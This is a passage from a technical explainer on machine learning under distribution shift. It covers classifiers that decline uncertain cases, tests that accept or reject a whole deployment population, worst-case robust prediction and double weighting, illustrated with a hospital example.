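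Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this by training models on eight handwritten lowercase letters and testing them on two mixtures. In one, half the images were capitals. In the other, an imagined attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 nearly identical copies of each.

A simple version of the approach trained a classifier to tell training images from test images, and declined to classify images that clearly came from the test set. With a suitable threshold, it had low error on both mixtures while declining few ordinary lowercase letters. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides what to decline without using deployment data, had an error rate of 0.8% on the mixture with capitals but failed on the attacker's copies.

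#### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee can require a lot of data. For the cutoff rules, with 10,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled cases, the theorem limits mistakes to about 19% and declined training-type cases to about 9%, at 95% confidence. A million of each would reduce these limits to about 2% and 1%. For some classes, every method needs about four times as many labelled examples to halve the limits.

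Noisy outcomes, like those in the hospital example, make the problem harder. Goldwasser and colleagues show that even when some classifier in the class is wrong for 2% of cases in both training and deployment, no method can guarantee that both rates stay below 5%.

Rejectron also has to find the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset, which can take impractically long even for simple classes of classifier. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) reduced this requirement with the Slice-and-Dice algorithm. It splits the inputs by predicted label, then trains classifiers within each part to recognise deployment cases while almost never mistaking a training case for one. It declines to predict on the cases these classifiers recognise.

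Developers can approximate this with ordinary software by heavily penalizing mistakes on training cases. Kalai and Kanade proved that PQ learning is exactly as hard as learning with this kind of one-sided caution. For some simple rules, an efficient method would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole population

A hospital may want to know whether it can use a model at all. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study learners that either return a classifier or reject the entire deployment population. If the learner returns a classifier, the classifier's deployment error must be at most $\epsilon$. If the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, the learner must return a classifier. Both conditions must hold with high probability.

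One of their algorithms compares *moments*, which are averages of the features and of products of up to $k$ features. If any moment differs too much between training and deployment, the algorithm rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the training labels and predicts from its sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if enough moments match, the average squared difference is nearly the same in both populations. The true rule need only lie between two polynomials that are close together on average.

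The moment test would reject hospital A because its share of patients under 40 differs so much from the study's, even though reweighting can correct that shift. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) considers a *tolerant* test, which must accept any shift up to a total variation distance $\theta$. One of its error bounds includes the term $2\theta$. Hospital A's distance is 0.4, so this term alone would add 80 percentage points to the bound.

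Fast algorithms also require training inputs with a convenient distribution, such as a normal one. Even then, some classes of rules are much harder to learn with a certificate than without one. For rules in which adding a risk factor never changes a prediction from ill to healthy, learning with a certificate takes time exponential in the number of features $d$, while known methods for learning without a shift take time exponential in roughly $\sqrt{d}$. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to regression and neural networks. For bounded training inputs, its algorithms match the best known running times for ordinary learning.

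Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that rejecting whole populations and declining individual cases are equally hard if the training distribution can be anything. When a learner rejects a population, it has detected a difference between the training and deployment samples. Their construction uses that difference to divide the inputs into regions. It declines to predict in regions that contain almost only deployment cases and trains a separate classifier in each region where the learner accepts. At hospital B, this could produce a model that still makes predictions for patients under 65.

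The equivalence also means that certifying even linear classifiers is probably impractical without assumptions about the training data. The 2026 paper avoids this problem by letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses within the training support, before it sees any deployment cases. These are still new labels, but they may be easier to obtain than labels for inputs outside the training support.

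#### What the certificate leaves unchecked

When no classifier in the class is perfect, the certified error includes the joint error $\lambda$ from the impossibility theorems. Here, $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of training and deployment errors that a single classifier can achieve. Hospital B still can't estimate $\lambda$ without outcomes from its older patients.

The standard guarantee is also loose. It limits the error to $\lambda$ plus the best training error in the class plus $\epsilon$. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that this limit can be three times the best possible error even without a shift. If the best classifier is wrong on 9% of cases in both the training and target data, $\lambda$ is 18% and the limit is 27% plus $\epsilon$.

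Stavropoulos instead judges a classifier $h$ by its *shift multiaccuracy error*:

$$\text{SMAE}(h) = \sup_{f}\left[P_{te}(h(x)\ne f(x)) - P_{tr}(y\ne f(x))\right]$$

Here $f$ ranges over the class, and no term needs deployment labels. Take the classifier that achieves the joint error $\lambda$. In deployment, $h$ can be wrong only where it disagrees with that classifier or where that classifier is itself wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives

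$$R(h) \le \text{SMAE}(h) + \lambda$$

If the shift multiaccuracy error is close to zero, the limit in the example falls from 27% to about 18%. The unknown $\lambda$ remains.

### Predicting for the worst case

A model can also answer every case but become less confident as training data become scarce. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, treat prediction as a game. The model assigns probabilities to the labels, and an imaginary opponent chooses the outcome probabilities that would cause it the greatest deployment loss. The opponent must match certain averages measured in the training data. With the logarithmic loss, the most cautious version of their solution is

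$$\hat p(y|x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{p_{tr}(x)}{p_{te}(x)}\,\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\right)$$

The function $\phi$ describes an input together with a possible label, and fitting the model determines $\theta$. The density ratio is the inverse of the importance weight. With two labels, it acts as a power on the predicted odds. Suppose the fitted score would give odds of 9 to 1 at a ratio of 1:

| Patient at hospital B | Ratio | Odds | Probability of the favoured label |
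|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 3 | 729 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 40 to 64 | 0.8 | 5.8 to 1 | 85% |
| Over 64, three among 10,000 in the study | 0.001 | 1.002 to 1 | 50.1% |
| Over 64, none in the study | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Without evidence about the older patients, a 50% prediction has the smallest worst-case logarithmic loss. It isn't an estimate that half of them will fall ill. The logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so a 50% prediction has a loss of 0.69 whether or not the patient falls ill. A 99% prediction has a loss of 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong.

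The same reasoning applies to error rates. If hospital B guessed at random for its older patients, its expected overall error would be 23.5% whatever their outcomes, compared with a worst case of 38.5% for the original model. But if the original model would have been wrong for only 15% of the older patients, guessing would raise the expected overall error from 13% to 23.5%.

### Weighting both samples

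Importance weighting has trouble where deployment cases are much more common than training cases. The robust method can become overconfident where training cases are much more common, as the 99.9% in the table suggests. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, combine the two approaches. They give each training case a weight $\beta(x)$ and each deployment case a weight $\alpha(x)$, chosen so that $\alpha(x)\,p_{te}(x) = \beta(x)\,p_{tr}(x)$. For any limit $C$ above zero, one solution is

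$$\beta(x) = \min\left(w(x),\,C\right), \qquad \alpha(x) = \min\left(\frac{C}{w(x)},\,1\right)$$

Clipping only the training weights would bias the estimate. Here the deployment weight $\alpha$ falls by the same factor, so the weighted averages over training and deployment data still agree. In regions with no training data, $\alpha$ is zero.

In the study with three older patients among ten thousand, setting $C$ = 10 lowers their training weights from 1,000 to 10 and raises the effective sample size to about 6,800. But $\alpha$ for the hospital's older patients is then only 0.01, which would reduce odds of 9 to 1 to almost even.

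The caution appears only in the probabilities. Multiplying all of a patient's label scores by the same positive $\alpha$ doesn't change which score is highest, so a hospital that looks only at the predicted label won't see the warning. Segovia-Martín and colleagues also define a version of the classifier that ignores $\alpha$ at prediction time, and it would label a 70-year-old without any sign of uncertainty.

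#### Experiments

Segovia-Martín and colleagues estimate both sets of weights by extending kernel mean matching. They first tested double weighting on artificial data from two clusters. Importance weighting did badly when one cluster was common in deployment but rare in training, and the robust method did badly in the opposite situation. Double weighting did well in both. Every sample contained both clusters, although they describe these as cases where one support doesn't contain the other. In the most extreme case, one cluster made up 5% of the training data and 55% of the deployment data, so training covered it thinly and its weights were about 11.

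They then compared methods in 21 scenarios with standard datasets. Double weighting with the 0-or-1 loss had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 17 of them. The table gives classification errors for four scenarios, including two where another method did better:

| Scenario | Importance weighting | Relative weighting | Robust | Kernel mean matching | Double weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood, shift in first feature | 55% | 29% | 34% | 32% | 30% |
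| Breast cancer, shift in main component | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Haberman, shift in third feature | 33% | 33% | 36% | 42% | 35% |
| Newsgroups, computing or talk | 37% | 37% | 40% | 34% | 11% |

In 16 scenarios, the researchers created the shift by sampling cases above and below a median with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and choosing different probabilities for training and deployment. Both halves of the data therefore appear in training, and the weights reach only about 2.3. The five newsgroup scenarios had a natural shift, because the training and test messages came from different periods. There, double weighting had errors of 11% to 22%, compared with 34% to 41% for kernel mean matching. The main comparison doesn't include an unweighted model, so it is hard to tell how much of this gain came from the weights. None of the experiments tests a region known to be empty, such as ages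 over 64 at hospital B.

### When caution leaves too little to use

Liu and Ziebart acknowledge that robust predictions can be too cautious to be informative, especially with many features. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no features, a typical deployment patient has 60 of them and a typical training patient has 50. The density ratio for that deployment patient is about 0.13, which shrinks odds of 9 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1, a probability of 57%. The model becomes nearly useless even though every combination of features could occur in training.

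They respond by letting developers choose how far each pattern in the training data should carry over. They divide the features into groups called *views*. For a view $v$ with features $x_v$, one option replaces the overall ratio with $p_{tr}(x_v)/p_{te}(x_v)$, so only a shift in that view reduces the view's influence. If each of the 100 features were its own view, the ratios would be 0.83 or 1.25, instead of 0.13 for the whole patient.

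At hospital B, a view containing age would not influence predictions for older patients, but one containing blood pressure still could. Relying on the blood pressure view assumes that the study's findings about it also hold for patients over 64, which the study's data can't confirm.

In an artificial example, Liu and Ziebart gradually widened the area over which they assumed the training patterns would hold. The deployment loss first fell, then rose when the area covered the whole deployment distribution. They needed deployment labels to measure this, so a developer without any has to choose the area some other way.

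The value of declining also depends on who handles the declined cases. Suppose hospital B's doctors are wrong for 20% of older patients. Leaving those patients to the doctors gives an overall error of 14.5%. Using the model for everyone instead gives 17.5% if the model is wrong for 30% of older patients, but 13% if it is wrong for 15%. The hospital can't tell which option is better without outcomes for older patients.

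Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a classifier may decline to classify people from some groups far more often than others, and that designers may use this option instead of collecting representative data. They discuss commercial systems that classify gender from photographs and are highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces. In such cases, they recommend collecting more diverse training data, even at greater expense, or sometimes not using machine learning at all.
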